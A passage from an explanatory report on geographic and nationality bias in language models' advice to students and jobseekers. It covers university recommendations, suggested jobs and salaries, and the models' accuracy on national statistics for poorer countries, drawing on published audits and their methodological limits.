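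The GRS also doesn't measure how often a model recommends each country, which is the main concern about these models. Gemma scored higher for South Africa (0.92) than for the US (0.89), although it named four South African universities and 21 American ones. A model could recommend American universities to 99 students out of 100 and still score well for South Africa if it recommended a top South African university to the remaining student.

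A score of zero can also be misleading. Shailya and colleagues describe India as "completely invisible" to all three models. Gemma and Mistral named no Indian universities, but Llama named one. Llama's score for India was still zero because the formula multiplies by local reputation, which was zero for that university. If Llama had named only India's best-ranked university instead, the score would have been 0.84.

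Naming only one of India's 46 ranked universities is still a poor result, especially since some of the invented students were Indian. But models also scored zero for some rich countries. Gemma did so for Germany and Australia, and Mistral for Italy and Japan.

The QS list causes a further problem for countries like Nigeria, which has far more than two universities. A university that local employers respect may not appear in the ranking. It would then count as worthless in the reputation score, however useful its degree was for finding a job in Lagos.

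### What happened when students asked for somewhere closer

Shailya and colleagues also tested a simple fix, adding a sentence to the prompt to ask for universities "regionally accessible from my location". The table shows the GRS with and without this sentence.

| Country | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 0 → 0.52 | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.52 → 0.53 |
| Nigeria | 0 → 0.34 | 0.29 → 0.38 | 0 → 0.37 |
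| South Africa | 0.92 → 0 | 0.84 → 0 | 0.86 → 0 |
| India | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Brazil | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The models evidently had some information about Ghanaian and Nigerian universities that they didn't use until the student asked. South Africa's fall to zero is harder to explain, because it has some of the continent's best-ranked universities and should be an obvious regional choice for many African students. The published results don't show whether the models stopped naming South African universities or named only ones with no reputation score. Llama's scores for Germany, Italy and Japan, all rich countries, also fell to zero.

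Results on other measures were mixed. With the extra sentence, Gemma named universities in 37 countries instead of 22, and Mistral in 43 instead of 27. Accessibility rose for Gemma and Llama, as the student wanted, but fell slightly for Mistral. Llama's total recommendations doubled to 26,794, or about seven per prompt, so its results before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

The demographic score fell for all three models, mainly because the newly suggested universities had lower reputations. Shailya and colleagues treat this as a loss of quality, but the score would also fall if a student asked for somewhere nearby and got a respectable local university that QS doesn't rank.

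The test shows that one added sentence can change the answers a lot without reliably making them more local. It is weaker evidence about prompts in general, because the sentence refers to "my location" when the student has given only a nationality, so the model has to guess where they are. A prompt such as "I live in Recife, want to work in Brazil and can't pay foreign fees" would be a fairer test and might work better. More elaborate corrections, such as giving the model local data, might also help.

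### Would larger or newer models do the same?

The closest test on larger models is Liu, Wang and colleagues' *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?* (2025). They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as career advisers and score three named universities out of 10. They repeated this for hundreds of combinations in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and German.

Universities tended to score higher when the prompt was in their own country's language. In Chinese, China's universities scored about half a point above their average across all six languages with both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude. In English, US universities scored 0.01 above theirs with GPT-4 Turbo and 0.14 with Claude. A Chinese student could therefore get a more favourable view of Tsinghua by asking in Chinese. The test didn't include Hindi or Portuguese, so it is unknown whether an Indian or Brazilian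 student would benefit in the same way.

Liu and colleagues also didn't test which universities models suggest on their own, the step where the small models did worst. They put the universities in the prompt, so the models only had to judge them. A model could rate a good Indian university fairly when asked about it and still never suggest it unprompted.

Model size did make a difference in a related test. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) told models to act as a professor who could share a paper, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people, one from the Global North (roughly, rich countries) and one from the Global South (mostly poorer countries). GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the person from the South. Two small models tended to choose the person from the North, including Llama 3.1 8B, the model that recommended Edinburgh to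 everyone.

The large models' preference mostly followed national income, and was weak or absent when both people's countries were equally rich. AlDahoul and colleagues note that their large and small models also differ in training data and in how developers trained them to behave, so size may not be the cause. The result is a good reason not to assume that the university audit's findings apply to today's leading chatbots. But a model that favours helping a Nigerian student won't necessarily recommend a Nigerian university, and that preference might even make it more likely to suggest Oxford.

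Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute and the University of Kentucky analysed more than 20 million ChatGPT queries comparing places on qualities such as intelligence, safety and innovation. ChatGPT consistently favoured richer places, according to CADE's *Oxford Internet Institute study finds ChatGPT reinforces global inequalities*. If that pattern extends to universities, larger models could favour those in rich countries, as small models do.

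Part of the tilt may reflect prestige rather than geography. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, had four models score candidates who were identical except for their name and university. A prestigious university added 0.19 points out of 10, and a university in a developed country added 0.13. Both effects are small. Candidates from UNAM, Mexico's leading public university, scored at least as high on average as those from Framingham State, a little-known American one.

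Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache also cite Gupta and Ranjan (2024), in which 72% of the universities that models suggested were elite, though elite universities enrol under 9% of real students. A model that mostly recommends famous universities will send students to the US and UK even if it is not biased toward those countries, because so many famous universities are there. That would also explain why Llama sent Americans to Edinburgh. If such a model were told to consider more countries, it might just recommend the most famous university in each.

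The difference between rich and poor students does appear in newer models. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, tested six models as school counsellors, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. When the prompt gave only a label such as "low-income", advice about college scored 0.42 points lower on a four-point scale than it did for a student with no label, and 0.47 points higher for an affluent student.

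Concrete details such as grades and attendance cut the average bias across all the groups tested from 0.19 to 0.07, and GPT-5.2 showed very little bias overall. The students were all in American schools, so the test can't show which universities these models would recommend to a Ghanaian student. But it suggests that some of the stereotyping in the university audit arose because the prompts included so little information about each student.

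### When a foreign degree is the better choice

Recommending a foreign university can be reasonable if the student wants a specialism that no university at home teaches, has a realistic chance of a scholarship, or plans to work abroad. The benefit is less certain for someone who means to return home and apply for ordinary jobs.

The best experimental evidence comes from China. Chen (2020), in *The Value of US College Education in Global Labor Markets*, sent more than 27,000 fictitious applications for business and computing jobs there, randomly varying the country where the applicant had studied. Employers were 18% less likely to call back applicants with American degrees than those with Chinese ones. Even graduates of very selective American universities were less likely to get a callback than graduates of the least selective Chinese universities.

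Chen attributed the result to employers knowing little about American education and expecting these applicants to be harder to attract and keep, according to The PIE News, an education news outlet. Prejudice against foreign degrees doesn't seem to be the reason. The experiment covers only online applications in China, so it leaves out jobs that graduates find through contacts or by staying abroad. China has strong universities, and a foreign degree may help more in a country with few good master's programmes.

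Research on whole countries is more favourable to studying abroad. According to a University of Oxford summary (2024), Maia Chankseliani and Joonghyun Kwak found that study abroad by students from low- and middle-income countries had no significant short-term effect on poverty at home, but was associated with lower poverty over 15 years. They suggest that returning graduates bring back skills and ideas. This benefit to the country doesn't show that individual students earn back their fees.

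Most students can't pay those fees. According to EL Gazette, the same researchers describe self-funded study abroad as largely restricted to affluent students and recommend more scholarships. Edinburgh may be an excellent suggestion for a Nigerian student with full funding, but a chatbot should at least mention the University of Lagos to a student who wants to work in Lagos and whose parents would have to sell land to pay for Edinburgh.

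## Does a user's nationality lower the jobs suggested?

In a test of the 2023 ChatGPT model, nationality sharply lowered the level of jobs suggested for one group, Mexicans in the United States. The evidence of a similar effect for people from other low- and middle-income countries is weaker. The model's suggestions for Indians and Pakistanis paid about as well as those for Italians, and a 2025 study found stereotyping mainly in raw models that few people chat with. Nobody appears to have repeated either test on the commercial models of 2026.

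### The friend who might have to go home

In *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, Salinas, Shah and colleagues (2023) told two models that a friend had just lost a job in the United States and would have to go back to a named country if they couldn't find a new one. They asked which jobs the friend could look into in the meantime and what each job paid on average. They varied the country and the pronoun ("he" or "she"), used three wordings, and repeated each prompt 50 times.

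The researchers tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta. They asked ChatGPT for a list of common nationalities to use in the tests, and the list included none from Africa.

The table shows the median yearly pay of the suggested jobs, in thousands of US dollars, for some of the countries.

| Country the friend might return to | ChatGPT, "he" | ChatGPT, "she" | LLaMA, "he" | LLaMA, "she" |
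|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 30 | 29 | 45 | 43 |
| No country given | 33 | 45 | 59 | 56 |
| Japan | 87 | 85 | 58 | 60 |
| Pakistan | 88 | 89 | 62 | 66 |
| India | 88 | 93 | 80 | 77 |
| Italy | 89 | 89 | 55 | 60 |
| Switzerland | 106 | 105 | 67 | 53 |

ChatGPT suggested software and quality-assurance engineering for Mexicans in less than 15% of its answers with each of the three wordings. For every other nationality, it suggested them in more than 90% of its answers with two of the three wordings.

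National income doesn't explain this pattern. ChatGPT's figures for Brazil, China, India, Jordan and Pakistan ranged from $87,000 to $93,000, about the same as for Japan, Spain and Portugal. A few rich countries, such as Australia and Switzerland, had figures over $100,000. LLaMA's figures were also lowest for Mexicans, but they were highest for Indians. They deserve less weight because LLaMA's suggestions included "Bed Warmer" and "Arabian Princess".

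Salinas and colleagues connect the Mexican result to a long history of discrimination against Mexican Americans, and to hostile media coverage that the models may have learned from. A stereotype about one group of migrants in one country explains the numbers better than a general ranking of countries by wealth, so the result is little evidence of how ChatGPT would have treated a Ghanaian or a Bolivian.

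Answers to prompts that gave no nationality were outliers, though Salinas and colleagues had expected them to fall near the average of the others. This was clearest in ChatGPT, where the pay was closer to the figures for Mexicans than to those for any other nationality. With one wording of the prompt, ChatGPT suggested retail work in nearly all of the answers with no nationality, but in no more than 61% of the answers for any given nationality.

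The researchers attribute this to the wording of the prompts. The prompts for different countries differed by only one word, but the version with no country also left out the United States and the risk of having to leave it. That risk may have mattered a lot, because someone who must leave the country unless they find a job sounds like a skilled-work visa holder. ChatGPT may therefore have suggested jobs suited to an engineer, whereas a laid-off friend with no visa problem could equally be a shop assistant.

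If that is right, ChatGPT assumed that an Indian or Italian friend was a professional but didn't assume this of a Mexican friend. Visa rules don't explain the difference, because the United States has a work-permit category for Canadian and Mexican professionals that includes engineers.

### A larger test in three languages

In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025) extended the laid-off friend prompts to 25 countries of origin, including Colombia, Morocco, South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They used four sets of pronouns, two of them for non-binary people, and prompted the models in English, Spanish and German. The friend lived in the United States, Britain, Spain, Mexico or Germany, depending on the language.

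All five models came from the Llama family and had 7 or 8 billion parameters, about the same size as the models in the university audit:

- Llama 2 and Llama 3 were raw models, which learn to continue a text and have no special training in answering requests.
- Alpaca and Llama 3 Instruct had also gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and good answers.
- Latxa was a version of Llama 2 with extra training on Basque text.

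Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues combined three wordings, four pronoun sets and 25 countries, and repeated each resulting prompt 50 times, for a set of 15,000 prompts. They ran this set for 20 combinations of model, language and host country, 300,000 prompts in total. They used the Spanish and German prompts only with the two Llama 3 models.

To compare thousands of job titles, the researchers had another language model, Cohere's Command R+, sort them into 22 categories from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Human coders agreed with 87.6% of its choices in a sample of 250 titles. Random errors at this rate would probably obscure differences between countries more than create them. A bigger problem is that the categories describe the type of work, not its status. The transport category includes both airline pilots and delivery drivers, so a model could suggest pilot jobs to Canadians and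 delivery jobs to Colombians, and the category counts would not show the difference.

The researchers then measured how far the suggestions were from a perfectly even spread, which is itself a debatable standard. One of their two scores, the L2 norm, works like this:

L2 = √(sum of (observed share − even share)²)

For example, if four pronoun sets were evenly spread, each would have 25% of a category. If the actual shares were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the score would be √0.05, or about 0.22. An even spread would score 0. The other score, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the same two spreads with a formula from information theory. The two scores had a correlation above 0.99, which Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues take as a sign of reliability. But both measure distance from the same even spread, so they would tend to agree whether or not that spread was a good target.

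Neither score shows which nationalities are offered lower-status jobs, so a model that suggested law to every Colombian and cleaning to every Canadian would score exactly as badly as one that did the reverse. The finding about low-status work therefore comes from the researchers' reading of the charts. They report that Latxa and Llama 3 had sharp peaks for particular countries, and that in several cases people from countries such as Colombia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo got a disproportionate share of service or low-prestige job suggestions. They give no rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

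A country's poverty alone doesn't explain some of the peaks. In Llama 2's answers, Japan and Mexico dominated some categories, particularly food preparation and serving. This may have as much to do with the popularity of Japanese and Mexican restaurants as with ideas about status.

### Gender and country together

Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues found that biases by gender and country could combine. Latxa and Llama 3 often suggested low-status jobs associated with women to women and non-binary people from countries such as Costa Rica and Morocco, and kept high-status jobs for Western men. Women from rich countries still faced some bias. For Canadians, Latxa tended to suggest project management with masculine pronouns and caregiving or cleaning with feminine ones.

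A test of gender alone or country alone can miss bias that depends on the combination of the two. Suppose a model suggests cleaning to Moroccan women and Canadian men, and management to Moroccan men and Canadian women. Cleaning and management are then suggested equally often for both countries and both genders, although Moroccan women are offered only cleaning.

### Were the tuned models really less biased?

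The instruction-tuned models had the lowest bias scores, and Llama 3 Instruct did best in every condition. This is encouraging, since almost everyone who chats with a model uses a tuned one. However, the base models often didn't suggest any jobs, which weakens the comparison. In English, Llama 3 produced only 7,837 suggestions, or about 14 for each combination of country and category, while Llama 3 Instruct produced 281,124, or about 500 for each.

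Small counts tend to be uneven by chance, just as 12 rolls of a die rarely give two of each number. Some of the raw model's measured bias is probably noise, so the benefit of instruction tuning may be smaller than measured. The tuned model's balanced results are more reliable because they come from many suggestions.

The same problem affects the finding on language. Spanish prompts gave more balanced results than English or German ones, but Llama 3 also produced almost six times as many suggestions in Spanish as in English. Llama 3 Instruct gave plenty of suggestions in all three languages and was also more balanced in Spanish, so noise can't be the whole explanation. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues think the pronouns in the Spanish prompts may have influenced the models less because Spanish speakers usually leave pronouns out. That could reduce gender bias, but it doesn't explain why bias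 by country fell too.

The host country had no consistent effect on bias. Mexico was the only host that wasn't a rich country, so the prompts set there come closest to the situation of someone looking for work in a poorer country. For those prompts, the researchers report only how evenly the models treated different nationalities, not whether the suggested jobs made sense in Mexico.

### What newer models do

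The 2023 results may not apply to newer models, because the direction of bias has changed in related tests. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on matched résumés and found that gender bias in hiring reversed between model generations. GPT-3.5-turbo, the model that Salinas and colleagues tested, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later with complete gender data favoured women or showed no gap.

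Two tests of salary advice and estimates show smaller effects than the Mexican one, though neither varied nationality. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, what starting salary a user should request for a job in Denver, Colorado. For the same job at the same level, the models tended to suggest higher figures to users who called themselves expatriates and mostly suggested lower ones to refugees. The choice of word matters because people often call a British engineer abroad an expatriate and an Indian one a migrant.

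Across sex, ethnicity and migrant status, 111 of 400 comparisons were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Sorokovikova and colleagues also combined the labels with the highest average figures into one persona, an Asian male expatriate, and those with the lowest into another, a Hispanic female refugee. The expatriate was given significantly higher figures in 35 of 40 tests.

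*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models on 2,484 full résumés, each in 12 versions that suggested different genders and ethnic groups. Every model's average salary estimate was about 1% to 3% higher for the male versions, and differences between ethnic groups were less consistent. In the laid-off friend test, by contrast, ChatGPT's figure for Mexicans was about two-thirds lower than for most other nationalities. A full résumé leaves a model less to guess from a stereotype, which fits Adamczyk and colleagues' finding that concrete details reduced bias in school counselling.

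The closest test of 2026 commercial models compares people from different regions of China. Di, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, had six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, choose between two people who were identical except for their home region. Three of the nine tasks involved jobs of low, middle and high prestige. For the high-prestige job, every model picked people from its most favoured region almost every time and people from its least favoured region almost never, a gap of at least 94 percentage points.

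The models largely agreed on which regions to favour for work, and these tended to have larger economies (average correlation 0.76). This looks more like a ranking by wealth than the 2023 results did. But the work score averages all three jobs, so a region's score also rises when the models choose it for the low-prestige one.

Forced choices also exaggerate preferences. A model with a slight preference for Shanghai can pick the person from Shanghai every time, so the gaps show how consistent the preference is but little about how strong it is. Before their test of academic requests, AlDahoul and colleagues gave the models one request at a time. Every model approved every request from every country, and preferences appeared only once the models had to turn someone down. Job advice is usually more like the single request, since a chatbot can suggest good jobs to everyone. Di and colleagues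 show that current models still associate origin with suitability for work, but not that a user from a poor province would get a worse list of jobs.

### When the country should change the answer

In their study of nationality, Salinas and colleagues count it as bias if the suggested jobs change with the country in the prompt, while Eze and colleagues, in the African audit, count it against a model if its advice includes nothing local. These standards are compatible if the first applies to the country a person comes from and the second to the country where they will work.

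In the laid-off friend prompts, the person lives and is looking for work in the host country, so their country of origin shouldn't change the suggested occupations. In the African audit, the student was applying for jobs in the named country, so at least the advice on employers and job hunting should have changed with the country.

A fair test of career advice therefore needs both an origin test, which varies only where the person comes from, and a workplace test, which varies only where they will work.

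| Model's behaviour | Origin test | Workplace test |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the same answer | Passes | Fails |
| Changes the jobs whenever a country appears | Fails | May pass |
| Adapts to the place of work and ignores irrelevant origin | Passes | Passes |

A model that recommends Python, AWS and LinkedIn to every user would pass the origin test perfectly. So would one that recommends Edinburgh to every student, as Llama often did in the university audit. Used alone, an origin test therefore gives high scores to uniform advice, even though that uniformity makes the advice useless in Lusaka.

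Most fairness tests for language models have this weakness. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 of them and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. They built a set of 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently, as in a question about which groups American law has subjected to compulsory military service. They scored ten models in two ways:

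- **Difference awareness** is the share of questions calling for a difference on which the model picks the right group.
- **Contextual awareness** is the number of those correct answers, divided by the same number plus the cases where the model treated groups differently without good reason.

A test of career advice might include 100 questions in which the place of work changes and 100 in which only the user's origin changes. A model that adapts its answer correctly to every change in place of work, but also suggests different jobs for every change in origin, would score 100/100 for difference awareness and only 100/200 for contextual awareness. A model that gives everyone the same answer would score 0 for difference awareness.

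GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B were nearly perfect on popular fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. Telling models to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, and some models withdrew factually correct answers. For example, a model might correctly state that women are over-represented in an occupation, then deny it when told to avoid bias.

The questions are mostly about American law and society, so they don't directly test career advice. But they make it likely that an instruction such as "don't let nationality affect your answer" would remove some useful facts about Kenya along with the stereotypes about Kenyans.

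Models may be able to tell when group membership should matter if they consider that question separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, decide this before answering. This gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 comparisons with other prompting methods. The researchers think that models otherwise fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. However, correcting a model's first decision sometimes failed to improve its final answer.

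### What "I am Kenyan" could mean

Someone who writes "I am Kenyan. What jobs should I look for?" may be in Nairobi, or in Manchester with a visa about to run out. These two people need different advice, but the sentence doesn't show which of them is asking.

A model can mistake an international student for an immigrant even when the user volunteers personal details. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), an Asian international student gave ChatGPT their age, gender and country of origin before asking about burnout and family obligations. ChatGPT described the student as "an immigrant building a life in a new country". The student felt the mistake made the advice less relevant. The same mistake in career advice could be harmful, because a student who plans to go home needs different contacts and qualifications from one who plans to settle.

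The language of the question is also a poor guide to where the user works. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked seven models about subjects such as taxes and labour protections without naming a country. When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5% of their responses to English prompts used American rules. A Kenyan who writes in English, as many would, could therefore get American advice if the model treats "Kenyan" as a fact about the person but not about where they work.

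Wang and Suresh recommend that chatbots ask where the user is, or say which country the answer applies to. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that the best reply to their prompts might have been a question about the friend's qualifications. Neither their scoring method nor that of Salinas and colleagues gave credit for asking.

The young adults in the mental health study wanted better follow-up questions but found it tiring to keep explaining their background. For job advice, one question would usually be enough: "Which country do you want to work in?" If the user doesn't reply, the chatbot could give advice for Kenya, state that assumption, and add a line on what would change for jobs abroad.

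Chatbots that remember earlier conversations could avoid repeating questions, but they may also apply stereotypes when a user's origin is irrelevant. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models and found that stored information about users tended to narrow the range of options they offered. The user profiles included age, education and economic status but not country, so the effect of a remembered nationality is still unknown. It would be safer for a chatbot to remember where someone wants to work than only that they are Kenyan.

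## Are the salaries and hiring facts right for the user's country?

Models get many more national statistics wrong for poor countries than for rich ones. Almost nobody has checked how often they get wages, employers and licences wrong outside rich countries. The best evidence on pay is a 2025 study of online freelancers, in which all eight models recommended higher average rates than the freelancers were asking.

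### What freelancers charge and what models recommend

Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *When AI Sets Wages*, collected 60,000 profiles from a leading freelance platform, taking the first 10,000 in each of six fields, including bookkeeping, web development, graphic design and virtual assistance. Eight AI models each recommended an hourly rate in US dollars for every profile. The freelancers were asking $23.60 on average, while the models' average recommendations ranged from $30.72 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to $45.77 (Gemini 2.5 Flash).

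To isolate the effect of location, the researchers changed only the country in the American and Filipino profiles. They give detailed results for GPT-4o and report that location had a similar effect on the other models.

| Profiles from | Freelancers' own average | GPT-4o, true country | GPT-4o, country swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (4,876) | $58.76 | $71.12 | $32.81 (as Philippines) |
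| Philippines (10,694) | $12.41 | $19.07 | $39.40 (as United States) |

For one photo editor with over 500 completed jobs, GPT-4o recommended $35 an hour in the US and $25 in the Philippines. It explained the lower figure partly by saying that the Philippines "provides cost-effective labor".

Cohen and colleagues treat the location effect as a bias, because people can do this kind of work equally well from anywhere. But they prompted the models to base the rate partly on location, so some difference between countries was inevitable. The freelancers' own rates are also an imperfect benchmark, because they are asking prices and the study doesn't show how many clients paid them.

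With the original prompt, GPT-4o recommended a 107% higher rate for a Filipino profile when the country was changed to the US. Adding an instruction not to use location cut this gap to 54%. A more forceful instruction, that location should not affect the rate "in any way", cut it to 25%.

The milder instruction worked mostly by raising the Filipino figure from $19.07 to $24.70, about twice what these freelancers were asking. This made the advice fairer by the researchers' standard but moved it further from the going rate.

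### What a wrong rate costs someone who sells abroad

An ordinary employee needs to know the local wage. A web designer in Manila with American clients, however, has to consider two markets, because the clients have American budgets but can also hire another designer in Manila. Neither a typical Manila salary nor a typical American rate is a safe guide to what the designer can charge.

If she sells 30 hours a week at $12.41, she earns $372. At GPT-4o's $19.07, she would earn the same from about 20 hours, so she would earn at least as much as before if she kept two-thirds of her work. At $39.40, the rate for the same profiles with an American location, she would need only nine and a half hours, but might struggle to sell even those. Cohen and colleagues warn that recommending high rates could reduce hiring, though they didn't measure this.

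A recommended rate can also be too low. GPT-4o would recommend about $33 an hour for a freelancer in the Philippines whose experience resembled that of the American freelancers. If her clients would have paid $45, she would lose $12 an hour.

Asking for a lower rate doesn't necessarily win a freelancer more work. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) tested a model that screened freelancers for recruiters. The model marked people down about as much for rates that differed from the recruiter's target as for mismatched skills, and it seemed to treat low rates as a sign of inexperience. It penalised people with too little experience or no history on the platform most heavily, so a bad rate recommendation is riskiest for newcomers.

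She would do better to ask what freelancers in the Philippines with similar experience charge American clients. She can check the answer against the platform's listings, whereas most salaried workers have nothing similar to check against.

### Small American cities had the same problem

*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) found that the median salaries models suggested for different occupations correlated highly with official US medians. But national figures can hide local errors, and an older study found many of them.

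*Big City Bias* (Campanella and van der Goot, 2024) tested five models on 384 US metropolitan areas. The questions covered driving times, staff numbers at large local employers, and salaries for nurses, software engineers and warehouse workers. Campanella worked for the job site Indeed, which supplied the salary data. The table shows the average errors of GPT-4, the strongest model in the study.

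| Question | Ten largest areas | Ten smallest areas |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 13.2% | 23.4% |
| Employer's local staff | 68.6% | 244.2% |
| Commute time | 56.5% | 232.8% |

On a salary of $70,000, an error of 23.4% is about $16,000. The employer figures were bad almost everywhere, which matters to anyone using a chatbot to find out who is hiring locally. The published table gives another model, Llama 2 70B, identical errors for employers and commutes, presumably because of a copying mistake.

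A likely explanation for the difference between New York and the smallest American cities is that people have written less about small places. Currency, main language and the national statistics system don't explain it, because the cities share all three. Campanella and van der Goot note that a Wikipedia search found 114,067 results for New York and 1,516 for Eagle Pass, Texas. But they didn't test this explanation directly, because they compared errors with population rather than the amount of text. Population accounted for only about 17% of the variation in GPT-4's salary errors.

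Newer tests still find that models have weak knowledge of local numbers in the US. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker) tested models on questions about American counties. The models got 56.8% of narrative questions right but less than 15.5% of numerical ones. Models that struggle with US county figures are unlikely to have reliable pay figures for a district in Malawi.

### How well models know figures for whole countries

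Models have long been able to rank places roughly by how well off they are. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) asked five models to rate 2,000 locations worldwide from 0.0 to 9.9. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings for infant mortality put places in nearly the right order (correlation 0.83). The models' ratings also had consistent errors, such as ranking places in Africa and India too low for population density.

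The models also tended to rate people in poorer places as less intelligent and less hard-working. This is stereotyping rather than a factual error, but a model that associates poverty with a weak work ethic is a worrying source of career advice.

Putting countries in order is easier than giving the right number. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models released in 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, including unemployment, for about 200 countries. They scored each answer like this:

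Error = |model's answer − true figure| ÷ the larger of the two

If unemployment is 5% and the model answers 10%, the error is 0.5. The average error was 0.346 for high-income countries and 0.480 for low-income ones. Unemployment was among the statistics with the largest differences between groups of countries.

Some of the gap may come from the formula, because the same absolute error scores higher when the true figure is low, as it often is in poor countries for some of these statistics. An answer that is 0.2 tonnes too high for carbon dioxide per person scores an error of 0.5 if the true figure is 0.2 tonnes, but only about 0.01 if it is 15. But the pattern held for nearly every model and statistic, so the formula is unlikely to explain all of the gap.

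### What newer models and web search have changed

The strongest models of 2026 still answer population and health questions much less accurately for Nigeria than for the UK and the US. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about Nigeria and the equivalent questions about the other two countries. In English, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 got 28% or 29% right for Nigeria and 66% to 79% for the UK and the US.

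Language was a smaller problem. Averaged over all eight models, accuracy on the Nigerian questions fell nine points from English to Yorùbá, and asking the models to answer in English barely helped. Two small models adapted for African languages did no better on Nigeria than the large ones. A chatbot that is fluent in Hausa may therefore be no more accurate about the Nigerian economy than one that isn't.

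The grading allowed for rounding but otherwise counted each answer as right or wrong, so the 71% marked wrong may include near misses. A wage figure within 10% of the correct one would usually be good enough for a jobseeker.

The questions also covered a narrow range, and 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions came from a single 2024 health survey. The models may have done badly because they saw little of such a recent survey in training. Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation because the models did just as badly on the 2006 census, but only three questions used that census.

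They also tested Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 98% of questions about politics and 96% of those about culture, but only 26% of those about statistics. A user who tests a chatbot by asking about the president or a famous landmark will therefore overestimate the accuracy of its figures. The culture score may also overstate the model's knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the US, but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

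Models perform worse on some poorer regions than on others. *ListQA* (2026), a test based on Wikipedia, found that models did worst on African and Asian topics but did as well on South American topics as on North American and European ones. About 78% of its questions concerned North America, so the results for other continents are less certain.

Some new models seem to have a good sense of relative incomes across countries. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) had five models decide how much money would make up for a one-hour delay to a user's appointment, for users in 193 countries. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, average income explained over 80% of the variation in these amounts between countries. It explained much less with the other three, and under one wording of the prompt, Mistral Large 3 gave every country the maximum of $25. The results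 suggest some models could at least place a country's pay in a plausible range, though this isn't a test of wages, since nobody knows the correct payment for a delay.

Web search could help more than switching to a newer model. In the WorldBench tests, letting a 2023 Cohere model look up documents online cut its average error from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap in error between rich and poor countries fell from 0.15 to 0.02. But this was only one model, and World Bank statistics are easy to find online. The starting pay of a lab technician in Lusaka may not be on any website, and a search could turn up an American salary page instead. Afolabi and colleagues expect that access to official tables would help with the Nigerian questions too, but they didn't test models with search.

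### Wages, employers and licences are mostly untested

No known test compares chatbots' figures for ordinary wages with real wages in a developing country. Salary audits mostly test whether models treat people equally. Sorokovikova and colleagues set their audit in Denver, and *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) found that models recommended $2,408 more for men than for equally qualified women. Such audits can detect unequal treatment without showing whether the recommended salaries are realistic.

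There is also no known test of whether chatbots get occupational licences or application rules right in these countries, or whether the jobs they suggest exist there. The African audit counted references to local institutions but didn't systematically check what the answers said about them. The closest legal test is *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026), which has models answer exam questions and classify disputes over matters such as unpaid wages, but doesn't cover advice to jobseekers.

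*RADAR*, a World Bank study (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), came closer to everyday questions. It asked four models about 20 public services in 166 countries, including help with finding a job, government-supported training and unemployment benefits. The prompts stated where the user lived, and the models could search the web. But the scoring rewarded specific answers that cited official sources, not correct ones, so an answer that linked to an outdated rule could still score well.

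Jordan and colleagues say they lacked the resources to check the actual rules for 20 services in 166 countries. A smaller test could cover the licensing rules for electricians, nurses and teachers in ten countries with a few weeks of phone calls.

### A wrong fact, or a fact about the wrong country?

A chatbot can invent a salary figure or give one that is accurate for a different country. An office worker in India might ask what white-collar jobs there pay per month. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), which draws on ILO data, puts the average at $1,740 in India and $7,778 in the United States, after adjusting for local prices. The table shows how the user could interpret three possible answers given on the same basis.

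| Chatbot's answer | Closest match | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| $7,800 | United States | Right fact, wrong country |
| $4,000 | Neither country | Wrong fact |
| $1,700 | India | None |

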